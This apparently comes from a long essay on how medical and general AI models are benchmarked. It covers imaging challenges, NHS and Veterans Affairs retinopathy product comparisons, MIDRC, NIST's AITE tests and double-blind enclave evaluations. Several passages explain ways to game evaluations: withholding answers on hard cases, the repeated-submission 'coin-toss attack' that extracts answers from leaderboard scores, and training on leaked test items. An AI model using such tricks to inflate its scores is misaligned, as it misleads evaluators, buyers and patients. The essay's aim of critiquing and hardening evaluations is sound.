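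Even biopsy results are somewhat uncertain. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a plan to test the same program on London hospital records, cites a British study in which pathologists matched the consensus grade 78% of the time. They agreed less often on cancers with a Gleason score of 7, the lowest score that counts as significant.

In the mammography challenge, the labels recorded whether a breast had cancer but not where. Teams that had their own images with the tumours marked did significantly better, so the ranking partly measured access to good training data. A program could also earn credit for flagging the breast with cancer because of a harmless spot. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by also checking where a commercial program and 1,258 human readers had marked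 the lesion.

Outsiders can rarely judge how much such problems matter. Reinke and colleagues found that for 74% of tasks, organisers did not report how much the people labelling the images disagreed with each other or with their own earlier labels.

### How the scoring rule can choose the winner

Many challenges ask programs to outline an organ or a tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area (or volume) shared by the program's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas (or volumes). A perfect match scores 1. Suppose two programs, A and B, outline a tumour on five scans.

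| Scan | Dice score of A | Dice score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 1.8 |

B wins if the organisers average the scores and then rank the programs, but A wins if they rank the programs on each scan and then average the ranks. Both methods are reasonable. A doctor who checks every outline would save more time with A and would notice its failure on scan 5, but B is safer if nobody checks the outlines.

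A could also win under the first method by returning nothing for scan 5. If the rules ignore missing results, A's average over the other four scans is 0.90, which beats B's 0.86. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) recalculated the results of outlining contests from 2015 and found that a quarter of the 419 programs that had not won would have come first if they had left out their worst cases. Counting a missing result as zero prevents this, but hiding the scans doesn't, because a program can be written to return nothing when it is unsure.

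The choice of measure can also change a contest's ranking. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between two outlines, and a common variant ignores the largest 5% of gaps. In one contest, a program ranked last of ten under the original and first under the variant.

The ranking of algorithms can also change depending on which expert labelled the scans. Maier-Hein and colleagues compared the rankings for 13 pairs of experts who had labelled the same scans. The rankings differed in 15% of these comparisons under the Dice score and 62% under the Hausdorff variant.

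The choice of test cases had an even larger effect. The researchers repeatedly re-ranked the programs on random samples of each contest's test cases. Under the Dice score, the winner's position was stable in only 21% of the 56 tasks. Small test sets are one likely reason. Across all tasks held up to 2016, the median number of test cases was 20. Of the methods compared, ranking programs by their mean score, rather than their median, gave the most stable winners.

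In an earlier paper, *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* (2018), Annika Reinke and colleagues pointed out that organisers could exploit these weaknesses too. In a close contest, an organiser who chooses the ranking method after seeing the results can pick the winner.

### Attempts at repair

The simplest answer is to make organisers publish their rules before the challenge. Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 details readers need about a challenge, from the origin of the scans to the handling of missing results. The median task had reported only 62% of them. MICCAI then required proposals for 2018 challenges to fill in at least 90% of a shorter list, and all 16 proposals filled it in almost completely.

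MICCAI's working group on challenges also started the initiative behind *BIAS* (2019), a guideline for reporting on a contest after it ends. The guideline includes a checklist that organisers can submit to a journal with their paper, so that reviewers can see what is missing.

Metrics Reloaded, a framework published in 2024, helps organisers choose measures that suit the medical problem. A related paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, collects common mistakes. In three of 138 challenges, for example, the organisers had unknowingly used two versions of the same measure in one ranking. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) presents free software that shows how uncertain a ranking is.

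PI-CAI went further than most challenges by publicly registering its study and fixing the statistical analysis in advance, as clinical trials do. This also protects against organisers changing the research question after seeing the results.

A published plan helps only if somebody checks that the organisers followed it. Maier-Hein and colleagues warned in 2018 that such checks were expensive and did not yet exist. Reinke and colleagues later found that only 40% of peer-reviewed challenges used the data licence the conference had approved. The licence does not affect scores, but it is one of the easiest promises to check, and organisers may well have departed from other parts of their plans too. Half of the tasks still did not report how organisers selected their cases, though some of those contests took place before the guideline appeared.

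### After the prize

Most challenges are single events. In the sample from 2018 to 2023, 71% were new and only 6% had reached a fifth edition. Only 31% accepted submissions after the official end. The data had become unavailable for 8% of the tasks with a clear licence, and 3% of all tasks had a dead website. A developer with a better program may be unable to compare it with the old winner, and a hospital cannot find out whether a program that won in 2019 still performs well.

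Releasing a test after a contest lets people keep using it but makes it easier to game. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026) reports that after a 2024 ultrasound contest, the organisers released the scoring program and the encrypted answers. In principle, anyone can now test a model as often as they like. Encryption doesn't prevent the coin-toss attack, which needs only the scores.

Funding explains part of this neglect. Maier-Hein and colleagues observe that funders usually pay researchers to solve a problem, not to build and maintain a good test of the solutions. Challenge topics therefore depend on who is willing to release data and organise a contest. Reinke and colleagues found that 70% of tasks used data from the United States and that MRI's share of tasks was over four times its share of actual scanning.

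Saha and colleagues disclose that PI-CAI received money from Health~Holland, a Dutch public-private programme, and from the European Union. Its follow-up drew many of its new scans from two other EU-funded projects. Like CASP, it has therefore depended on successive research grants.

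## Health services that test commercial AI on their own records

A hospital choosing an AI product wants to know how the versions on sale perform on its own patients. It can seldom learn this from research competitions, because few entrants are finished products and most competitions run only once. A large health service can run its own tests because it already holds years of scans, the decisions its staff made about them and often a record of what later happened to the patients. It can compare rival products on those scans without the images leaving its control.

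Two of the largest tests of this kind concern diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. England's National Health Service (NHS) photographs the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two. Up to three trained graders examine each person's images, which total over 12 million a year. Several companies sell software that could check the images first and pass only the doubtful cases to graders.

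### The London eye-screening platform

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these products on all 202,886 screening visits that the North East London programme recorded in 2021 and 2022. The visits covered 126,365 people and about 1.2 million images.

Clinical staff removed names and other identifying data from the images, then loaded the images into a trusted research environment, a secured computer system where approved software can process data but nobody may remove it. The human grades and the patients' age, sex and ethnicity were stored separately, where the companies could not access them. Each company had 15 months to deliver a version of its software that could run offline on the researchers' server. The team ran all eight programs on the same machines and only afterwards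 matched the outputs to the grades, using a code number for each visit.

The answer key was the final human grade for the worse eye. A visit counted as referable if the patient needed to see a hospital specialist, and 24,479 of the 201,438 visits with complete grades met that standard. The key is less reliable when the first grader sees no disease, because a second grader checks only 10% of those cases. A product that spots something the first grader missed will therefore usually be marked wrong.

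| Product | Referable cases found | Proliferative (most severe) cases found | False alarms among non-referable visits | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| Eyenuk | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| Evolucare | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| Artelus | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
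| MONA.health | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

The products differ mainly in how readily they send visits to human graders. Among 10,000 visits, about 1,215 would be referable. NEC's software would miss 16 of those but leave 7,350 visits for people to grade, saving only about a quarter of the work. MONA.health's software would save more than three-quarters of the work but miss 192 referable visits. Nearly all of the missed visits would be by patients with mild retinopathy and some damage to the macula, the centre of the retina. MONA.health's software would also miss about three of the roughly 98 proliferative cases.

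The NHS expects its human graders to find more than 85% of referable cases and to clear more than 80% of the others. In the table, only Remidio's product meets both standards. This comparison is a little unfair to the products, because they flag any sign of retinopathy, including signs too mild for a referral, and in this role a false alarm only gives a grader more work. The screening programme could also catch some of the missed cases by sending everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader as well. Screening with the least sensitive product would then find 87% of referable cases, and the share of visits left for graders would range from 35% to 77%.

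Rudnicka and colleagues chose the size of the test so that they could compare ethnic groups, calculating that they needed 200,000 visits to estimate the detection of proliferative disease about equally precisely for White, Black and South Asian patients. For the two more severe grades, each product's results usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, and the team concluded that performance was equitable. The gaps were wider for referable disease as a whole. Retmarker's product detected 87.6% of cases in White patients and 80.3% in Black patients, and Artelus's detected 91.0% and 83.9%. False alarms also varied, with Eyenuk's software flagging 35.8% of White patients without referable disease and 48.1% of Black ones. "Equitable" is therefore a fair description of performance on the disease most likely to cause blindness soon, but it is too generous for milder cases,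 though human graders also disagree most about those.

The NHS Transformation Directorate and two charities, the Health Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, paid for the study and had no part in its design or analysis. One participant, NEC, also supplies the software in which the host, the North East London programme, stores its screening records. Rudnicka and colleagues state that no company had used these images to develop a product. NEC's false alarm rate supports this, because its algorithm flagged 61% of the people with no visible disease, which a system fitted to this population would be unlikely to do. A permanent platform would still do well to keep the roles of supplier and participant separate. NEC Health now advertises its algorithm as validated by the study.

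The NHS does not yet buy on this basis. Kingston University, which helped to build the platform, says in *World first platform to evaluate AI disease detection systems demonstrates safety* that the NHS selects AI mainly on cost-effectiveness and on whether a product matches human performance, and pays too little attention to differences between ethnic groups. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* reports that the team wants a national version that would host approved products centrally. Screening centres would send in their images and get the results back in the patient's record. The host could then test a new version of a product on the old images before using it on new ones. This would remove a weakness of NIST's face recognition results, which is that the algorithm submitted for testing may differ from the product sold.

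### The Veterans Affairs comparison

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the military, had hosted a similar test some years earlier. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) used 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans from the department's hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. Five companies sent seven algorithms, each locked and already installed on a workstation. The researchers ran the workstations without an internet connection and securely erased them afterwards. This is a crude form of the model-to-data arrangement, but it needs no special platform and gives companies no obvious way to keep copies of the images.

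Measured against the department's original grades, the algorithms found between 51% and 86% of the cases that needed referral, a wider range than the 84% to 99% in London. They correctly cleared between 60% and 84% of the cases that did not need referral, a narrower range than in London. Part of the wider range in cases found comes from the department's rule of referring patients with any retinopathy, however mild. The London products also varied widely on the mildest grade, flagging between 44% and 97% of cases.

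Specialists then regraded 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. Judged against this stricter standard, the department's own graders found 82% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of the rest. Two algorithms found 93% of cases but raised more false alarms, and only one algorithm matched the human graders on both measures. The worst missed 25.6% of the proliferative cases, while the graders missed none. That figure is consistent with 11 misses in 43 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%, but even 15% would be alarming in a product for sale. All seven algorithms were already in clinical use or had a regulator's approval.

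Nobody outside the study knows which product this was. Lee and colleagues had agreed to hide the names so that companies would take part, and they labelled the algorithms A to G. Hospitals therefore learned that some products were dangerous, but not which ones to avoid.

The differences between the two cities also show why a health service might want to test algorithms on its own images. Atlanta routinely used eye drops to dilate patients' pupils, but Seattle did not. Graders could not use the images from 16% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, and the algorithms did better overall in Atlanta. A hospital that photographs undilated eyes would overestimate the algorithms' performance if it relied on Atlanta's figures.

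### The companies that declined

The Veterans Affairs team invited 23 companies to an anonymous test, and five (22%) took part. The London team invited 25 that seemed eligible, and eight (32%) took part, even though it published every result under the product's name. The studies were years apart and aimed at different markets, so London's higher share doesn't prove that hiding names fails to attract companies. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health joined the Veterans Affairs test but not London's, although both were on London's list. Remidio joined only the London test.

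Six companies were invited to both studies and took part in neither: Google, RetinAI, RetinaLyze, SigTuple, Intelligent Retinal Imaging Systems and IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* cites a sensitivity above 96%, reported by a Google team in 2016. It also cites a trial with 900 participants in which IDx's product, the first that US regulators allowed to detect retinopathy without a doctor, found 87.2% of cases. Both products may be excellent, but buyers cannot compare these figures with the London ones because they come from different patients and different answer keys.

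The eight volunteers reveal little about the market. Six of them found more than 85% of referable cases. Based on this study alone, the share of all 25 products that would exceed 85% could be anywhere from 24% (6 of 25), if none of the 17 absent products would, to 92% (23 of 25), if all of them would.

An assumption about why companies decline can narrow the range of possible pass rates. Suppose companies with passing products are twice as likely to join as companies with failing ones. The observed six passes and two failures would then be the expected result if the market had 15 passing products and 10 failing ones, with 40% of the first group joining and 20% of the second. The true pass rate would be 60%, compared with 75% among participants. If companies with passing products were three times as likely to join, the true rate would be 50%.

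Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have declined because they feared poor results, and that those that volunteered may have trained their systems on populations like London's. A company may also have declined because it had no plans to sell in Britain, or because it runs its software only in its own cloud, which is the reason Amazon gave for staying out of NIST's face recognition tests. Nobody knows how many companies declined for each reason. It would therefore be unfair to treat every absent product as a failure, and the statement that "commercial systems found 84% to 99% of cases" applies only to the products that were tested.

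A purchasing rule could give companies a reason to take part. At present, a company that stays away can rely on its own figures and loses nothing. If the NHS announced that from a certain date it would buy only products that had been tested on the platform, with results published by name, a company that stayed away would lose access to one of the largest screening programmes in the world.

If a health service bought only tested products, companies that expected to fail would still stay out of the test. The quality of their products would remain unknown, and the published average would still overstate the industry's performance. But the missing results would matter much less to patients, because the health service would not be using those products on them. The rule could also exclude small companies that cannot prepare an offline version, and the health service would have to run the test often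 enough not to shut out new products. A softer rule would let a hospital buy an untested product if it explained why. I expect that would work less well, because a hospital could always cite a low price.

### A national reserve of hidden scans

While the London and Veterans Affairs teams each built a test for one disease, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), hosted at the University of Chicago, set out to keep hidden scans ready for tests covering many diseases. Three American professional bodies lead it: the American College of Radiology (ACR), the Radiological Society of North America and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. It began in August 2020 as a collection of images from COVID-19 patients and has since turned to cancer and other chronic diseases.

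MIDRC publishes about 80% of its data and sequesters the other 20%. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) explains how it divides each new batch from hospitals. A computer program first finds patients who already have scans in MIDRC and puts their new scans in the same set as their old ones. Otherwise, a developer could train a model on one of a patient's scans and have it tested on another. The program then groups the remaining patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, it assigns patients at random, four to the published set for every one to the sequestered set.

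This method keeps the two parts more alike than a simple random split would, as Baughan and colleagues showed by dividing a sample of 5,000 patients 2,000 times with each method. It helps little with rare groups. The categories allow 9,072 combinations, more than the number of patients, and the sample included only 17 American Indian or Alaska Native people. About three of them would be placed in the closed part, too few for a useful test.

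The program splits each hospital's patients between an open part and a hidden part used for testing, so a system trained on the open part is tested on images from the same hospitals. This matters to buyers because the system's score may not carry over to a hospital that never contributed data. Baughan and colleagues plan to deliberately vary the mix of patients in some tests, which would help with differences between populations but not with unfamiliar scanners.

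For each test, MIDRC randomly samples cases from the closed part of its data to match the product's claim and intended patients. It reports only summary results, not results for individual cases. Both measures make adaptive overfitting harder.

MIDRC's documents describe the purposes of testing more than the rules on who may request it. MIDRC (2023) mentions a Validation and Regulatory Working Group for "enabling the path to product", and MIDRC's home page in June 2026 listed research challenges and companies' bids for regulatory approval as uses for the closed part. Baughan and colleagues thought regulators' acceptance of such tests could speed up clinical use, but their paper sets no entry conditions or fee.

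MIDRC does not seem to have published how many tests it has run on the closed part. MIDRC (2024), an update for its funder's advisory council, reports 309,270 imaging studies taken in, 165,641 released and the number of newsletter subscribers, but gives no figure for tests. If the closed part is a fifth of the intake, it would hold about 60,000 studies, which is a lot for a service with so little visible use.

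The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) gets most of its money from the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, part of NIH. The first contract was worth $20 million over two years, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago awarded $20 million to host COVID-19 medical imaging center*. ARPA-H, a newer federal agency for health research, added a data project that was due to finish in 2025, according to ACR's *Congressional testimony House LHHS 2026*. OpenGrants' *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3* lists a later NIH award of $15.04 million with a deadline of 20 August 2026, which is probably when that contract ended.

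In May 2026 NIH published a notice asking which organisations could provide support services for MIDRC, according to G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026). The notice was market research and did not commit NIH to anything. MIDRC has won a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a private philanthropy, to add data from two sites abroad. According to MIDRC's home page, the closed part should "support long-term sustainability", which presumably means charging companies for tests. That would shift some of MIDRC's dependence from NIH to the companies whose products it measures.

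ACR (2026) reports that PRIMED-AI, a new NIH programme to develop tools that combine scans with other health data, will fund a Validation Center to test those tools independently. Applications were due on 2 October. The center's task is narrower than MIDRC's, but the programme guarantees it a supply of tools to test.

### Dutch and Swedish platforms and a plan for the world

Project AIR, led from Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested nine of 17 eligible products on X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals between June 2022 and January 2023. No purchasing rule required vendors to take part. Seven of the products looked for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, in 386 patients. The answer key came from CT scans, which show nodules much more clearly than X-rays, so a product could get credit for finding a nodule that doctors reading the X-ray had missed.

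Human readers reached an average AUC of 0.81. Four products did better, which MedImaging lists as Lunit (0.93), Annalise.ai (0.90), Oxipit (0.88) and Milvue (0.86). The other three showed no clear difference from the readers. The remaining two products estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, with typical errors of 0.57 and 0.63 years, against 0.68 for human readers. The study found no difference between these two and the readers, although HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays* reported that they "did not meet expectations".

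The results are still on a public leaderboard, and the team announced fracture detection as its next subject. The project had only 386 patients for lung nodules, so its results reveal little about the kinds of subgroups examined in London. The scores are also for software from 2022, and a buyer today would receive newer software.

In Sweden, the Karolinska Institute built a platform called VAI-B to test breast-screening software. Patient data stay on the institute's own computers, while the products run in a closed-off part of a commercial cloud that can add computing power when needed. A pilot processed more than 100,000 mammography examinations from three Swedish regions with products from three companies. A 2023 description of the platform showed that it worked but did not rank the products. The platform is especially valuable because Sweden's cancer register can reveal cancers that appeared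 after a radiologist had cleared the woman.

The most ambitious plan came from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards. In 2018 they set up a joint focus group on AI for health, which was to benchmark products on undisclosed data from many countries. Teams of volunteers would each take one medical problem, collect test cases and agree on the scoring. The group closed in 2023 after producing guidance and trial software. A broader initiative on AI for health took over, but the planned permanent international test was not set up.

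One likely reason is that neither organisation has patients. They needed hospitals to donate records, experts to label them and everyone involved to keep them secret, and no buyer was waiting for the results. The London team already had records from its own screening programme, and graders had labelled them as part of their normal work.

### From old records to a clinical trial

None of these tests shows that patients do better when a clinic uses the software. According to the review of screening in Croatia, most evidence on AI for retinopathy concerns diagnostic accuracy, and few trials have measured patient outcomes. Old records cannot show how graders behave once software has removed the easy cases, or whether a patient with a flagged image goes to the hospital. Lee and colleagues therefore call for prospective trials even of products that regulators have approved. Rudnicka and colleagues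 liken their approach to the phase 3 trials that drugs must pass. The two share a fixed plan and standards, but a phase 3 trial also measures outcomes in patients who receive the treatment.

Still, a trial would be a poor way to choose among eight products. About one London visit in 100 involved proliferative disease, so a trial with 10,000 visits for each product would include roughly 98 such cases per product. The margin of error on each detection rate would be more than three percentage points either way, nearly as large as the gap between the lowest and highest rates in the table (95.8% and 99.5%). The test on past records included 1,978 of these cases, used the same ones for every product and put no patient at risk.

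A failing result on stored records is more reliable than a passing one. Software that misses a quarter of proliferative cases in stored pictures should not go to trial, because changes in how the clinic works are unlikely to make up for those misses. Software that passes is ready for a trial, or for a cautious introduction in which people keep checking a sample of the pictures it clears.

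## Blind tests for general AI models

Each product in the eye-screening tests did one job, so a health service could test it on one kind of record. A company with a general AI model sells it to hospitals, police forces and physics laboratories, and no single institution holds hidden data for all of those uses. NIST is trying to gather such data from many owners through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced on 27 July 2026 (NIST, 2026). The first tests are for vision language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text.

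### How AITE works

Outsiders can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that no one else can access and a task to perform on it, then learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same items. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In the early phases, it chooses data providers by how easy their tests would be to add and how much impact the tests would have.

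The road map has four phases. In the first, now under way, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners. In the second it wants to add a small number chosen for variety, in the third a large number, and in the fourth it would keep expanding with no set limit. NIST eventually wants a fully automatic service with hundreds of tests, covering open models as well as the leading ones from companies and universities. The road map gives no dates for the later phases.

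NIST promises in its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that isn't secret but that agencies must still guard. The road map, however, lists sufficient security for such information among the features of AITE "in its full realization". NIST may be referring there to operational records from other agencies, but a company about to hand over a valuable model would want to know which protections already exist.

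NIST will publish the results on a leaderboard, with each model's name, its scores and their margins of error. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, this covers all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them, and a summary report will follow at least once a year. (The road map limits the leaderboard to "eligible" models and does not define the word.)

AITE's first three tests measure how well a model reads specialised images, not whether it is dangerous, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes AITE as focused on AI safety. The US testing centre runs separate, private tests of what the most capable models can do.

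### The first three tests

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and physicists hope to build computers from these dots. To tune one, they vary the voltages on its electrodes and plot the electrical response as an image. AITE's test uses 641 small patches of these images. For each patch, the model gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. NIST (2026) used an algorithm to calculate the correct probabilities from the geometry of the lines in each patch, and four specialists then checked the labels by eye.

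The score is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (oᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ)² / 3

where n is the number of patches, oᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to state j for patch i, and lᵢⱼ is the correct one. Lower is better. If a patch certainly shows a single dot and the model answers 20% none, 70% single and 10% double, its error on that patch is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.05. A model that knows nothing can answer one third each time, and its error will never exceed 0.22.

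The genome test is about variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. The model sees 10,000 pictures of DNA sequencing data, each with a list of the variants it supposedly contains, and must judge whether the whole list is correct (NIST, 2026). The pictures come from difficult regions of the genome, because most of the genome contains no variants. The score is the average of two error rates, the share of faulty lists that the model accepts and the share of correct lists that it rejects. A model that always gave the more common answer would therefore score 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

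For the public-safety test, people acted out scripted scenes on video, mostly filmed from a distance. The model sees three frames from a video and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event. There are 3,000 such sets. NIST (2026) scores the answers with a detection cost, which weights the two kinds of mistake by how much each matters and how often it can occur:

C = C_miss · P_event · P_miss + C_fa · (1 − P_event) · P_fa

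P_miss is the share of real events that the model misses, and P_fa is the share of uneventful sets that it flags. NIST assumes that 1% of what a camera sees is an event (P_event), and it sets the cost of a miss at 1 and of a false alarm at 20. It then divides C by the cost of the cheaper of two strategies that ignore the pictures, always saying yes and always saying no. Always saying no costs 1 × 0.01, or 0.01. Always saying yes costs 19.8. Dividing by 0.01 leaves

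C_norm = P_miss + 1,980 · P_fa

A model that catches 80% of events and raises a false alarm on one uneventful set in 1,000 would have a raw cost of 0.002 + 0.0198, or 0.0218, and a normalised cost of 2.18. A program that never reports an event has a normalised cost of 1, so by this measure the model is more than twice as bad as no detector. To beat that program while still catching 80% of events, the model would need a false-alarm rate below one in 2,475.

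A test with 3,000 sets can hardly measure a rate that low. One false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score. If fewer than 1,980 of the sets are uneventful, any model with a single false alarm scores worse than the program that always outputs "no". The test plan doesn't give the number of uneventful sets.

The weights are strange. The plan's introduction warns that a slow response can lead to deaths, yet the formula weights a false alarm, which a dispatcher can dismiss at a glance, 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency. NIST may have had in mind a control room with hundreds of cameras, where staff would soon ignore a system that kept raising false alarms. The formula already accounts for how rare events are, though, so the ratio still seems hard to justify. The two weights may have been swapped by mistake. With a miss at 20 and a false alarm at 1, the multiplier would be 4.95 instead of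 1,980, and the detector in the example would score a respectable 0.2.

### Results so far

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entrant, "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. NIST dates the model's submission to 1 May, almost three months before the launch. Testing of outside models was only due to start in August, so the lack of other entrants is weak evidence about demand.

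| Test | Items | Metric (lower is better) | Score without looking at the pictures | Example Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Public-safety video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 1 (normalised) or 0.01 (raw) | 0.07 |

On quantum dots, the model scored worse than someone who answers one third every time. Its answers could still reflect some knowledge of the subject, because squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Where the right answer is certain, a model that always claims full certainty and is right 60% of the time also scores 0.27.

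The genome result is odder because the error rate was above 0.5. Its margin of error runs from 0.549 to 0.572, so bad luck can't explain it. Reversing every answer would have lowered the error rate to 0.44. The model must have detected something in the pictures or the lists and linked it to the wrong answers.

The results page doesn't specify whether the video score, 0.0688 before rounding, is raw or normalised, and the two readings lead to opposite conclusions. If it is normalised, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events, which would be excellent. If it is raw, the model flagged roughly one uneventful set in 300, and its cost was almost seven times that of always answering no. The test plan makes the normalised cost the final metric, which favours the first reading, but the model's performance on the other two tests leaves some doubt.

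NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new datasets and tasks, because the tests so far cover so few. It says only that some generalisation might be possible once there are many. Until then, a hospital choosing a model to read X-rays can learn almost nothing from a leaderboard about quantum dots.

### What the rules leave open

None of the three test plans limits how often a developer may submit. The queue will slow developers down, but a company could put ten versions of a model in it at once. The genome test is the most exposed to the coin-toss attack because NIST reports its score to four decimal places. If correct and faulty lists are equally common, changing one answer moves the score by 0.0001, which is enough to change the last digit. By the formula given earlier, a developer with no knowledge of genetics could use 300 submissions of random answers to reach an error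 rate of about 44.5%, much better than Example Model 1's.

The quantum-dot score is rounded to two decimals, and one patch can shift it by no more than about 0.001, so rounding hides the effect of any single answer. But because the test has 641 items, a company that enters many variants is most likely to get a lucky score on this one. The four-month wait that NIST imposes in face recognition would deal with both problems.

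Developers can also practise on public images of the same kind as AITE's hidden test items. Since 2022, NIST has offered QFlow 2.0, a collection of quantum-dot measurements. *QDA2* (2023) lists its contents as 1,599 idealised simulations, two sets of 150,000 simulations with noise added, and 12 measurements from real devices. Training on this collection would be legitimate and might even help physicists, though 12 real measurements are few to learn from.

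The withdrawal terms for AITE are in a participation agreement that NIST does not seem to have posted with the test plans. The nearest guide is NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation Participation Agreement* (2024), for a test of voice recognition software. Like the face recognition agreement, it doesn't allow anonymous entry, or unrecorded withdrawal once NIST has the software. One line of the form still contains a request to join the "Face Recognition Vendor Test", so NIST evidently adapts each agreement from the last, and AITE's may well be similar. The promise to post results for all submitted systems also suggests this. If developers could withdraw after seeing a score, they could enter many variants and keep only the best.

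It is harder to guess what AITE's entrants may do with their results, because existing rules differ. The speaker agreement lets participants use results for their own purposes if they attach a disclaimer, while the rules for NIST's generative AI challenges forbid participants to advertise their rankings.

The largest omission is that the road map, the overview and the test plans contain no rule against data providers entering a model in a test on their own data, or even a duty to disclose their connection to the model. A provider's dataset must be inaccessible to others, but the provider has it, knows the right answers and proposed the task. Many owners of valuable data also build AI models or have invested in companies that do. OpenAI was in a comparable position with FrontierMath. NIST could fix this with a one-sentence rule excluding a data provider's own models and those of its partners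 from the ranking for that dataset.

Finally, NIST accepts "any model that can adhere to the API" without explaining where the model runs. Developers may have to hand over a model that fits NIST's test program, as in face recognition testing. The promise to protect submitted models suggests this. Alternatively, the model may stay with its owner and receive the pictures over the internet, as shown in NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*. In that case, the hidden pictures would leave NIST's machines during the first test of a commercial model.

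### Questions or weights

If a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers set by training), a tester can download them and run any test in private. But companies with the most capable models usually keep the weights to themselves. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that serious outside tests have therefore required either the tester to give its questions to the company or the company to give its weights to the tester.

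Testing a model through an API sends the questions to the company, so the tester has to rely on the company's promise not to train on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even an honest company could break that promise by accident.

If a company hands over its model's weights, the tester's questions stay completely secret, but anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and put it to harmful uses that the company would have blocked. Some testers get access to weights for work that requires looking inside a model, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements fail to protect both sides' privacy, especially the tester's.

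### Sealing both secrets in one machine

A secure enclave lets the tester and the company each put their secret into a machine that neither can look inside. Its processor encrypts everything in working memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The firm that owns the computer therefore can't read the data, even by removing the memory chips.

The tester also needs to know what the machine will do with the questions. The processor therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. It signs with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature. The attestation contains hashes, short codes calculated from each layer of software as it loads. If somebody alters a program, its hash changes. Where the source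 code is public and always compiles to an identical file, the tester can rebuild the program and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. The tester also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

Trask and colleagues explain the basic idea with an example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They write a short program that compares the two balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Each millionaire reads the program, checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it, and then enters their balance.

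An AI test is harder because the programs are secret too. The company doesn't want to show all the code that runs its model, and the tester may want to hide its scoring method. But code that nobody else has read could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out part of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data. Most of what a language model does is arithmetic on large tables of numbers, and the functions that do this arithmetic can't send data.

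To run a test, the company and the tester first agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Each side requests the attestation and checks it. If their programs have to fit closely together, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to practise on. They then upload the real model and questions with their code. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and nothing runs until both have approved. The enclave puts the questions to the model, releases the results to one side or both, as agreed beforehand, and shuts down.

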